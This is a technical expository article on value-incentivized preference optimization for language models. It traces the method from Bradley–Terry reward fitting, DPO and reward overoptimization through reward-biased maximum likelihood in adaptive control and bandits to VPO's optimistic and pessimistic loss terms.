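# Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization: Biasing a Reward Estimate Towards Optimism or Pessimism

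## Background: learning from comparisons and acting under uncertainty

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) is a method for training language models on human comparisons of answers. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) introduced it, and three other groups published closely related methods in the same month. VPO changes one step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a numerical reward to the comparisons and then trains the model to score well on it. A finite set of comparisons never fully determines the reward. VPO therefore biases the fit using the highest value any model could reach under the fitted reward, which pushes the estimate up or down where the comparisons leave it uncertain.

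### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from a model that already answers prompts tolerably, usually after supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. This model is called the reference policy, π_ref. A policy here is a language model that, given a prompt x, assigns each answer y a probability π(y|x). For each of many prompts, the model produces two answers and a person marks the better one. These comparisons form a dataset D of triples (x, y₊, y₋), where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the other.

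The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, links these choices to a hidden true reward r*. It assumes that

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

How often one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. The answer with the higher reward wins 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1, 88 percent when it is 2, and 98 percent when it is 4.

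To estimate the reward, one looks for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The likelihood loss is

ℓ(r,D) = −Σ log σ(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋)),

summed over the triples in D, and its minimizer is the maximum-likelihood estimate. A candidate reward that puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead pays 0.13 for that comparison. One that puts it 2 points behind pays 2.13.

The estimate of a reward gap becomes more precise with more comparisons. If one answer beats another in 7 of 10 comparisons, the estimated gap is log(7/3), about 0.85, but the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.2, so it is still uncertain which answer has the higher reward. With 700 wins in 1,000, the estimate is the same and the interval shrinks to 0.71 to 0.98. After a single comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in the winner's favor, so the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite unless the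 form of the reward model prevents it.

Adding the same amount c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the shifted reward from the original.

### The regularized value and direct preference optimization

The second half of RLHF trains a policy to earn a high reward without straying far from π_ref. The quantity it maximizes is the regularized value

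J(r,π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where the prompts come from a fixed distribution and the answers from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two probability distributions lie apart; it is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. The weight β > 0 sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Written out, J(r,π) is the average, over answers drawn from π, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Now define

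π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(r,x),

where Z(r,x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_r for π_ref in the average turns the value into

J(r,π) = β·E[log Z(r,x)] − β·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x))].

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the objective is maximized at π = π_r. The optimal value J*(r) is β·E[log Z(r,x)].

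Suppose π_ref gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. Then π_r gives the better answer 73 percent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.73 and its KL divergence is 0.11, so its value is 0.62. A policy that always gave the better answer would have an expected reward of 1 but a KL divergence of 0.69, so its value would be 0.31, which is lower than π_ref's 0.5.

For a language model nobody can compute Z, since it sums over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

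r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(r,x),

so every policy carries an implicit reward, the one for which it would be optimal. The troublesome last term depends on the prompt alone. It is a shift of just the kind that comparisons cannot see, and it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

−Σ log σ( β log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)) ).

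Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues show that restricting the reward to this form loses no generality, because among all rewards that differ only by a shift, exactly one has this form.

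### Overoptimization

The factor exp(r/β) amplifies errors in the reward. Suppose all answers have the same true reward, and the fitted reward is correct except for one answer, where it is 0.5 too high. If π_ref gives that answer 1 percent of the time, π_r gives it 60 percent of the time with β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, and under 3 percent with β = 0.5. Training a policy on a fitted reward thus moves probability towards answers whose reward is overestimated. Past some point, the true reward falls while the fitted reward still rises, which is called overoptimization.

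Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models. They then optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose, then fell. For the second method, it fitted the curve d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They chose this curve using runs up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. Training the proxies on more comparisons gave a higher gold score and less overoptimization, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance.

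Selection is part of the explanation. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 above the mean has an expected true reward only 1 above the mean. But Gao and colleagues point out that such noise would only slow the rise of the gold score, never reverse it, so there must be another cause. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to distribution shift. Training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the data, where the fitted reward is least reliable.

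The KL penalty is a crude defence against this because it depends only on the policy's distance from π_ref, not on how well the comparisons support the reward for the responses the policy comes to favour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

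DPO has the same weakness, even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d·(a − b log d), also describes how win rates judged by GPT-4 change as DPO-type training moves away from the starting model. A small example from Liu and colleagues shows one way this happens. Three answers, a, b and c, have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and π_ref gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset is one comparison, which a won against b. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), and any policy that never gives b and sometimes gives a minimizes it. Because c does not appear in the loss, one such policy gives a half the time and c, the worst answer, the other half.

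In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive how much the true reward can improve with a given amount of data, using a stylized model with normally distributed rewards. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly like the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. They tested the dependence on M over that same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and the fit was close (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). For the smallest proxy, though, log M without the square root fit about as well. Their theory also assumes that the pairs to compare were chosen before anything was learned about the rewards, but pairs could instead be chosen using what has been learned so far.

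### Offline and online learning

In offline learning, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed dataset. In online learning, the learner acts in rounds, and its actions determine what data it gets next. In online RLHF, the current policy generates the answers that people compare in the next round.

In both cases, the standard way to handle uncertainty is to use confidence bounds. As a simplified example, suppose people score answers directly instead of comparing them, and a single score has a standard deviation of 1. Then, with 95 percent confidence, an answer's true reward is within about 2/√N of the average of its N scores.

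| Answer | Scores collected | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

An agent that goes by the average picks B, a pessimistic agent goes by the lower bound and picks A, and an optimistic agent goes by the upper bound and picks C.

Offline, the choice is final. An answer with few scores may have a high average by luck alone, and taking the maximum selects for that luck. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that picking the highest average can leave an error of constant size even when the best option makes up nearly all of the data, because the rarely tried options are so noisy. The lower bound protects against this, and the reason takes one line. Write w(a) for the half-width of the interval around option a, L(a) for its lower bound, a* for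 the truly best option and â for the one with the highest lower bound. If all the intervals hold, then

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ r(a*) − L(â) ≤ r(a*) − L(a*) ≤ 2w(a*).

The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best option. The lesson also applies to learning from comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao showing that a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds.

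Online, an overestimate corrects itself. If C is worse than it might be, trying it produces scores, its interval narrows and its upper bound drops below that of a better answer. An underestimate is the dangerous error here, since a learner that goes by averages may never return to an option that began with bad luck. With U(a) for the upper bound and a_t for the option that has the highest one in round t, the mirror image of the argument above gives

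r(a*) − r(a_t) ≤ U(a*) − r(a_t) ≤ U(a_t) − r(a_t) ≤ 2w(a_t).

Now the loss depends on the width at the option just tried, and each trial shrinks that width. The rule of choosing the highest upper bound goes back to Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins in 1985. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the half-width √(2 log(T²/δ)/N), where T is the number of rounds and δ a small allowed probability of error. They show that an option whose reward lies Δ below the best is tried at most about 8 log(T²/δ)/Δ² times. The rule therefore drops bad options quickly and may take many trials to settle near-ties, though each of those trials loses little reward.

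The two settings need different measures of success. Regret is the gap between the best policy's value and the value of the policy in use, summed over all T rounds. For the upper-bound rule with A options, expected regret is at most 8√(AT log(T²/δ)). Ignoring the logarithm, this bound grows like √T, so the average regret per round tends to zero, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on that average.

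Learning from a fixed dataset produces a single policy, and its suboptimality gap measures how far it falls short of the best one. Mei and colleagues measure this gap in the regularized value J, while Liu and colleagues measure it in expected reward alone and allow any policy as the comparison.

Offline guarantees also depend on coverage, which measures how well the data represent the answers a given policy would produce. In the simplest case, it is the largest ratio, across all answers, between the policy's probability of giving an answer and that answer's share of the data. If the best policy always gives an answer that makes up 1 percent of the data, the ratio is 100. In Chen and colleagues' offline guarantee, the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to this ratio. Only the best policy's ratio matters, so the data can leave out bad answers without weakening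 the guarantee.

### Why the bounds are hard to compute for neural networks

The intervals in the table came from counting. A language model rarely produces the same long answer twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one, and anything known about a new answer has to come from its similarity to old ones. If the reward is linear in a fixed list of d features, a d-by-d matrix summarizes the comparisons, and the interval's width for any answer can still be computed from that matrix and the answer's features. No comparable formula exists for a neural network, because training changes the features.

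A more general definition uses no features. It takes the set of all rewards whose likelihood loss is within some margin of the minimum, and the rule is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in that set. Theorists have proved guarantees for this rule, but running it requires searching, for each candidate policy, through all the networks that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the earlier provable methods for offline RLHF either assume linear rewards or include steps that can't be carried out for a language model. A practical substitute is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently, though this takes more compute than training one.

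By early 2024, the common training methods used neither the optimism nor the pessimism that theoretical work supported. DPO includes no pessimism beyond its KL penalty. Mei and colleagues note that its online versions collect new comparisons from the current policy without any incentive to explore.

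## 1979 to 2023: adding the value to the likelihood in control and reinforcement learning

The value term comes from adaptive control, the field of engineering where a controller must learn how a system behaves while running it. At each time step t, the controller takes an action, the system moves to a new state with some probability, and the controller receives a reward. The transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter θ*, which belongs to a known set of candidates. J(π,θ) is the long-run average reward per step of a policy π if θ is the true parameter, and J*(θ) is the highest such average that any policy can earn. J*(θ) corresponds to the optimal value J*(r) in RLHF, but without the KL penalty.

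### The closed-loop identification problem

In 1974, Mandl proposed controlling an unknown system by computing the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ at each step and taking the action that would be best if the estimate were true. Mandl proved that the estimate converges to the truth, but the proof requires any two candidate models to make different predictions for every action in every state, so that the controller learns about the whole system whatever it does. This condition is strong, and even a multi-armed bandit violates it. A bandit is a choice among several options, or arms, each with its own unknown average reward, so pulling one arm gives no information about the others.

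*Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) analyzes the case without the condition when the set of candidates is finite. The estimate still converges, and its limit correctly predicts how the system behaves under the controller's own actions, but it can be wrong about every action the controller has stopped taking. Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem, where the closed loop is the system and its controller running together.

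A learner chooses between two arms, A and B, with true average rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. Each arm's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries each arm four times, and A's rewards average 0.5 while B's average 0.2. B's average is that low or lower in 12 percent of such trials. The maximum-likelihood estimate of each arm's reward is its average so far, so the learner now pulls A. As long as A's average stays above 0.2, the learner never returns to B, so the estimate for B stays at 0.2 and every round adds 0.3 to the regret.

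The learner can underestimate B forever, because the estimate predicts 0.5 for A, A yields 0.5, and so nothing the learner observes contradicts it. If B's first scores had instead averaged 1.4, the learner would have corrected the overestimate, because it would have kept pulling B until the average came down towards 0.8.

The same asymmetry holds in general. Let θ̂ be the limit of the estimates and π̂ the policy that is optimal for it. Then

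J*(θ̂) = J(π̂,θ̂) = J(π̂,θ*) ≤ J*(θ*).

The first equality holds because π̂ is optimal for θ̂. The second holds because θ̂ and θ* make the same predictions under π̂, so they give it the same average reward. The inequality holds because no policy can do better than the best one. In the two-arm example, the first three quantities are all 0.5 and the last is 0.8. In their 2022 overview, *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, Mete, Singh and Kumar present this one-sided error as a reason for optimism in general. They argue that if the estimate can only err towards models whose optimal reward is too low, it makes sense to push it towards models whose optimal reward is higher.

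### Kumar and Becker's correction

Kumar and Becker (1982) introduced that push in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*. They multiply the likelihood of each θ by J*(θ) raised to the power α(t), choose the θ with the largest product, and then act optimally for it. Any positive, strictly increasing function of J* can take the place of J* itself. With the exponential function, taking logarithms gives the form in which Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) state the rule in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*:

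θ_t = the θ that maximizes α(t)·J*(θ) − ℓ_t(θ),

where ℓ_t(θ) is the negative log-probability, under θ, of everything the controller has observed so far. The method's usual name is reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation (RBMLE).

The weight α(t) has to grow without bound, but more slowly than t. To see why it must grow, compare the chosen θ_t with the truth. Since θ_t has the highest total,

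J*(θ_t) ≥ J*(θ*) − [ℓ_t(θ*) − ℓ_t(θ_t)]/α(t).

The bracket measures how much better the chosen model fits the data than the true model does. A wrong model can fit better by chance, but with m candidates, the probability that any of them is ever ahead by more than log(m/δ) is at most δ. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, this bound is 9.9, no matter how long the controller runs. Dividing the bound by α(t), which keeps growing, brings it to zero, so in the limit the chosen model's optimal reward is at least the true model's.

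The other condition, that α(t) grows more slowly than t, keeps the estimate consistent with the data. A model that mispredicts what the controller keeps observing has a log-likelihood deficit that grows roughly in proportion to t, and the value term grows too slowly to offset it. The limiting estimate therefore still predicts correctly under the controller's own actions, and the chain of equalities above still gives J*(θ̂) ≤ J*(θ*). Together, the two bounds give J*(θ̂) = J*(θ*), so the policy π̂ earns the best possible average in the real system. The model may still be wrong about actions the controller no longer takes, but those errors no longer lower the average.

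For the two arms, one can work all this out by hand. Suppose an arm has N scores with average p. Setting its estimate to v instead of p costs N(v − p)²/2 in log-likelihood, and if this arm is the best one under the estimate, it gains α·v through the value term. The best choice is v = p + α/N, for a total of α·(p + α/(2N)). The rule therefore picks the arm with the largest

p + α(t)/(2N).

Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) derive this formula and its counterparts for other score distributions in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*. Once A has many scores, its total is close to 0.5. B, with four scores averaging 0.2, has a total of 0.2 + α/8, which overtakes A's when α passes 2.4. If α stayed at 2, the learner could abandon B for good. If α(t) = √t and A's average stays at 0.5, the learner returns to B after 15 total pulls. If α(t) = t/10, it also returns, but it never settles because the bonus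 for each arm stops shrinking, and in the long run it spends 14 percent of its pulls on the worse arm.

Kumar and Becker's guarantee is that the long-run average reward equals the best achievable with full knowledge of the system from the start. Later papers extended this to linear systems with quadratic costs, to infinitely many states and to processes in continuous time. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how slowly the average reaches that level. A controller whose total shortfall after T steps grew like T/log T would satisfy it, but would still have lost 0.07 per step on average after a million steps. Lai and Robbins introduced regret as a measure only in 1985, together with the upper-confidence-bound rule, which became the standard form of optimism. According to Mete and colleagues, nobody analysed the regret of RBMLE until 2019.

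### Regret rates and measured performance

For bandits with separate arms, Liu and colleagues prove that regret grows only like log T if α(t) = C·log t with a large enough C. This is the best possible rate for a fixed set of arms. The formula p + α(t)/(2N) makes RBMLE an index policy: each arm gets a number that depends only on its own scores, and the learner pulls the arm with the highest number. RBMLE resembles the upper-confidence-bound rule, but its bonus shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N. An arm with 4 scores gets 25 times the bonus of an arm with 100, compared with 5 times under the upper-confidence-bound rule. RBMLE therefore concentrates its exploration on the arms with the fewest scores.

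For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the proof requires C to be at least 256σ²/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best two arms. In the two-arm example, that is 853. The regret bound is then about 1,700·log T, which falls below the worst possible regret of 0.3 per round only after about 63,000 rounds. The learner would also have to know Δ in advance. Liu and colleagues therefore add a version that estimates the gap as it goes and raises C gradually, by default as √(log t).

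They tested this version on ten arms whose best two differed by 0.01, over 100,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, against about a dozen rival methods. Its regret was often slightly lower than that of the best rival, usually information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss of each choice against the information it yields. Information-directed sampling has to estimate integrals at every step, so with 70 arms it could take tenths of a second per decision, while RBMLE took less than a millisecond. The theory does not explain this success, because the regret bound for the adaptive version includes the time until √(log t) reaches a threshold. For ten arms, unit noise and a gap of 0.01, that time is e to the power of 94 billion. In the experiments, the value term worked well with a weight far below the one the proof needs.

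Hung and colleagues extended the method to linear bandits, where each arm comes with a list of d features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. A pull of one arm now also gives information about similar ones. The learner picks the arm with features x that maximizes

θ̂·x + ½·α(t)·xᵀV⁻¹x,

where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate of the weights and V is the d-by-d matrix that summarizes the features of all earlier pulls. The quantity xᵀV⁻¹x is large for arms unlike those already tried. With a single feature for each separate arm, V just counts the pulls and the formula reduces to the earlier one, apart from a small regularization term. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution. Hung and colleagues use the normal likelihood as a stand-in, and their bound holds for any noise whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution.

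Their regret bound also shows how the choice of α(t) matters. Apart from a factor of roughly d·log T, it is the sum of

1/α(1) + … + 1/α(T), √T, and α(T).

The first of these terms grows in proportion to T if α is constant, and the last does if α grows in proportion to t. With α(t) = √t, all three are of order √T, and the regret is at most of order √T·log T. Kumar and Becker's two conditions thus become a trade-off with a definite optimum. Under this bound, the schedule C·log t that suits separate arms would give no useful guarantee for any C, because the first term would be of order T/log T and the factor d·log T would make it proportional to T again. Hung and colleagues prove the same rate when the expected score is a known increasing function of the weighted sum whose slope stays above a positive minimum.

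In 2021, Mete, Singh, Xi Liu and Kumar returned to the 1982 setting of Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. With α(t) proportional to log t, regret again grows like log T, with a constant that depends on the system. In their simulation of a random system with 20 states and 20 actions, RBMLE had clearly lower regret than a standard confidence-bound method (UCRL2) and a method that samples models from a posterior distribution. But computing J*(θ) now requires solving a planning problem, and the combined objective can have many local maxima. Mete and colleagues used a search method that may miss the highest one, and they list efficient computation as an important open problem.

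*The Reward Biased Method*, a later overview by Mete, Singh and Kumar, compares the two forms of optimism. The confidence-bound approach maximizes J*(θ) with the fitting error constrained to stay below a threshold. RBMLE drops the constraint and maximizes J*(θ) minus the fitting error weighted by 1/α(t). In a simulated linear system, the constrained method always picked a model on the edge of the confidence set, while RBMLE's choice usually lay well inside it and closer to the true model. RBMLE also had lower regret, which Mete and colleagues take as a sign that the usual confidence bounds are too optimistic. For linear systems, however, they could prove a regret bound only for a version of RBMLE that keeps the confidence set as an extra constraint, although dropping that constraint made almost no difference in simulation.

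Hung and Hsieh (2022) then used a neural network to predict the reward in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*. They proved that regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the network is so wide that training it is nearly a linear problem. One of their two algorithms avoids the large matrix V. For each arm, it takes some gradient steps on the log-likelihood plus α(t) times that arm's predicted reward, and then compares the results. This works for a handful of arms, but a language model would need a separate training run for every possible answer.

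### Maximize to Explore

The papers so far each treat one kind of problem. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, prove a guarantee for nearly all the kinds of reinforcement-learning problem that theorists know how to solve with limited data. (The first author is Zhihan Liu; Xi Liu led the bandit paper.) Their method, MEX, runs for T episodes of H steps each. Before each episode, it chooses the hypothesis f that maximizes

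α·J*(f) − L(f),

where J*(f) is the total reward that the best policy would earn in an episode if f were true, and L(f) measures how badly f fits the data so far. It then acts on that hypothesis and adds the new data. Liu and colleagues put the weight on L instead, which amounts to the same thing.

A hypothesis f can be a model of the system, with the negative log-likelihood as its loss L(f). It can also be a table or network of action values, which predict the total future reward of each action in each state. L(f) then measures how far each action's value is from the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. The value term can therefore be added to a loss that isn't based on a likelihood.

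No method can learn quickly if every failure leaves all other possibilities open. Consider a lock with 1,000 codes, only one of which opens it. The hypothesis "code 417 is right" fits every earlier failure perfectly until someone tries 417, so an optimistic learner may be disappointed 999 times. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a number called the generalized eluder coefficient, here d, is small. Add up, over all episodes, how much the chosen hypothesis overpredicts the reward of its own policy. Let E be the total error of these hypotheses on the data from the episodes before them. The assumption is that the overprediction is at most

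√(d·E) plus terms of order √(d·H·T).

If d is small, a hypothesis that fits the past can't keep being badly wrong about the future. For the lock, d is about the number of codes. If the reward of an action is linear in a few features, d is roughly the number of features, and a few trials rule out most hypotheses. The difficulty of exploration, as measured by d, depends on how much one trial reveals about others, so it can be low even when there are many actions.

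Liu and colleagues also assume that the truth is among the hypotheses and that the loss on the data reflects the expected error. If F is the number of hypotheses, the regret is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√( d·(H·log(HT/δ) + log F)·B·T ),

where B is 1 for models of the system and depends on the range of the loss for action values. Because F enters through its logarithm, going from a thousand hypotheses to a million only doubles that term. The dependence on T is the same √T as for linear bandits. The regret proof for VPO is an adaptation of this one.

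The weight α that gives this bound is proportional to √T, as in the linear case, but it stays fixed throughout. Liu and colleagues stress that solving the constrained confidence-set problem with a multiplier would instead require repeatedly adjusting the multiplier to the data. They also distinguish MEX from Kumar and Becker's method because the older method estimates the model and optimizes the policy in separate steps. This difference seems smaller than they suggest, because J*(θ) is already a maximum over policies, so the RBMLE rule as Hung and colleagues write it also chooses model and policy together. MEX mainly adds a wider choice of losses and a regret bound for a finite number of episodes. Milito and Cruz had also combined control and estimation in one objective, and *On the milito-cruz adaptive control scheme for Markov chains* (Borkar, 1993) proves that their scheme is optimal in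 the long run even with infinitely many states.

MEX removes the search over a confidence set, but the theorem requires maximizing its objective exactly, which is still hard. If f is a model, finding J*(f) means solving a full planning problem, and the solution changes whenever the model does. If f is an action-value function, the best first action can be read off directly, but the loss in the theorem subtracts the smallest error that any alternative hypothesis could have reached, to cancel the noise in the data. Finding that smallest error requires a second optimization inside the first. The right α also depends on d and the number of episodes, and d is rarely known in practice.

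Liu and colleagues therefore built approximate versions of MEX on two deep-learning methods, TD3 and MBPO. They tested them on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with rewards so sparse that undirected exploration seldom finds any, and report consistent gains over the original methods. If α is zero, MEX becomes the standard actor-critic method, in which one network (the critic) learns to predict rewards and another (the actor) learns to act on the predictions.

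### Pessimism by another route

From 1982 to MEX, this line of work always added the value term rather than subtracting it, because it aimed to fix learners that stop exploring too soon, and only optimism helps with that. Offline reinforcement learning separately adopted pessimism, choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable model or reward in a confidence set. The 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao on learning from comparisons uses this rule with linear rewards. The pessimistic rule is harder to compute than the optimistic one because it maximizes over policies while minimizing over models, and the worst model can change whenever the policy does. The optimistic rule maximizes over both, so a single search can cover them, as in MEX.

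## May 2024: the derivation and the two signs

Four papers posted in May 2024 brought the value term to language models. Cen, Mei and colleagues, who introduced VPO, used it with both signs. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on overoptimization, used it only for pessimism. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) used it only for optimism. One derivation covers the objectives of all four methods, though they differ in details.

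VPO fits the reward by minimizing

ℓ(r,D) − sign·α·J*(r),

where α > 0, and sign is +1 online and −1 offline. Online, a reward gets credit for a high optimal value, as in Kumar and Becker's rule. Offline, it pays for one. The learner then uses π_r, the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward r. Offline this happens once. Online, the learner draws a prompt in each round, generates two answers with the current policy, asks a person or another model which is better, and minimizes again over all the comparisons so far.

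### The shift that comparisons cannot reveal

As it stands, the objective has no minimum. Adding a shift c(x) to all the rewards for prompt x changes neither the likelihood loss nor the best policy, but it raises the optimal value by the average shift:

J*(r + c) = J*(r) + E[c(x)].

In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform π_ref and β = 1, the optimal value was 0.62. Adding 10 to both rewards raises the optimal value to 10.62 but fits the comparisons equally well. Online, this lowers the objective by 10α and can be repeated without limit. Offline, lowering both rewards by 10 has the same effect on the objective and can also be repeated without limit. The earlier work on control and bandits did not have this problem because the learner observed rewards directly or knew the reward function, which fixed the level of the rewards.

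Cen and colleagues remove the freedom with a calibration policy π_cal, a fixed distribution of answers that does not depend on the algorithm. They allow only rewards with

E_cal[r(x,y)] = 0,

where E_cal is the average over prompts and over answers drawn from π_cal. This condition fixes a single number for the whole reward function. Shifts that differ between prompts remain possible, say +5 on one prompt and −5 on another that is equally common, but they cancel in the average and leave J* alone.

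Any reward can be shifted to meet the condition, so the condition doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences. The zero is also arbitrary. In the published version of their paper, Cen and colleagues note that any other constant would give the same algorithm, because it would add the same amount to every candidate's value. The choice of π_cal does matter, because switching to another calibration policy changes J*(r) by the difference between the two policies' average rewards, which depends on r. So π_cal affects which of several equally good fits has the highest or lowest value.

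### From the reward to the policy

Even with calibration, J*(r) equals β·E[log Z(r,x)], and nobody can compute Z for a language model. The derivation gets rid of it in five lines:

J*(r) = E over answers from π_r of [ r(x,y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

= E over answers from π_r of [ β log Z(r,x) ]

= E_cal[ β log Z(r,x) ]

= E_cal[ r(x,y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

= −β·E_cal[ log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ].

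The first line is the definition of the regularized value, evaluated at the best policy. The second uses the formula for that policy, which makes the bracket equal to β log Z(r,x) for every single answer. An answer with a higher reward also has a higher probability under π_r, and the two effects cancel exactly. Since the bracket doesn't depend on the answer, it makes no difference who supplies the answers, so the third line can replace π_r with π_cal. The fourth line applies the same formula backwards, and the fifth drops the reward because calibration set its average to zero. (In the middle lines Cen and colleagues print log Z without the factor β, but their first and last lines are correct.)

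The result holds in the two-answer case. With π_cal = π_ref, the calibrated rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and the optimal value is 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12. The best policy gives the answers with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and the negative of the average of log(0.73/0.5) and log(0.27/0.5) is also 0.12.

Replacing π_r with π_cal works only because of the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, and the bracket would be the reward, which differs from answer to answer. The penalty turns a quantity that involves every possible text into an average log-probability over answers from a fixed distribution, which can be estimated from a sample.

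The likelihood loss can also be written in terms of the policy, as in DPO. Substituting both expressions gives the loss that VPO minimizes directly over π:

−Σ log σ( β log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)) )
+ sign·αβ·E_cal[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ].

Every policy that gives some probability to each answer π_ref can produce is optimal for some calibrated reward, namely β log(π/π_ref) minus its average under π_cal. A search over policies therefore covers all the calibrated rewards, and the calibration condition no longer appears as a constraint.

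The log π_ref in the second line is a constant, so the new part is αβ times the policy's average log-probability on answers from π_cal. In the offline case it has a minus sign, which makes it an SFT loss. Liu and colleagues arrive at the same formula and call the method regularized preference optimization. It combines DPO with imitation of a baseline policy, which plays the role of π_cal. Cen and colleagues cite two earlier methods that added an imitation loss to DPO, one to keep DPO from lowering the probability of preferred answers and one to improve reasoning. The derivation gives a reason for adding this loss and implies that reversing its sign should encourage exploration.

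### The value term as an advantage

Liu and colleagues deal with the unknown shift without a calibration condition. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, they subtract the baseline's expected reward from the value, which gives

J*(r) − E_cal[r(x,y)].

A shift raises both terms equally, so it cancels. Zhang and colleagues do the same in the optimistic direction. They start with a bonus for the highest reward any answer could have, then subtract from that reward the reward of an answer drawn from π_ref. For calibrated rewards the subtracted term is zero, so all of these objectives agree.

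The value term therefore measures an advantage: how much better than π_cal the best policy could do if r were the true reward. The formula from the background section, J(r,π) = J*(r) − β·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x))], makes this exact. Setting π = π_cal gives

J*(r) − J(r,π_cal) = β·E[KL(π_cal(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x))].

The left side is how much the best policy's regularized value exceeds π_cal's. It differs from the value term only by a constant, π_cal's own KL penalty. The right side measures how far the best policy is from π_cal. So if a reward allows a large gain over π_cal, its best policy is very different from π_cal.

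Both an optimist and a pessimist thus look for a reward that fits the comparisons, but the optimist wants one that leaves a lot of room for improvement over π_cal, and the pessimist wants one that leaves little. A pessimist can still assign high rewards to untested answers if π_cal gives those answers too, because pessimism lowers the gain from departing from π_cal. A pessimistic learner will therefore imitate the answers from π_cal even if they are poor.

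### The sign in three forms

The sign in front of the value term changes twice between the control literature and the code for a language model. It changes first because the older papers maximize the log-likelihood, while Cen and colleagues minimize its negative. It changes again when J*(r) is replaced by −β·E_cal[log π − log π_ref].

| | Log-likelihood, maximized over rewards | Loss, minimized over rewards | Loss, minimized over policies |
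|---|---|---|---|
| Online: optimism | + α·J*(r) | − α·J*(r) | + αβ·E_cal[log π] |
| Offline: pessimism | − α·J*(r) | + α·J*(r) | − αβ·E_cal[log π] |

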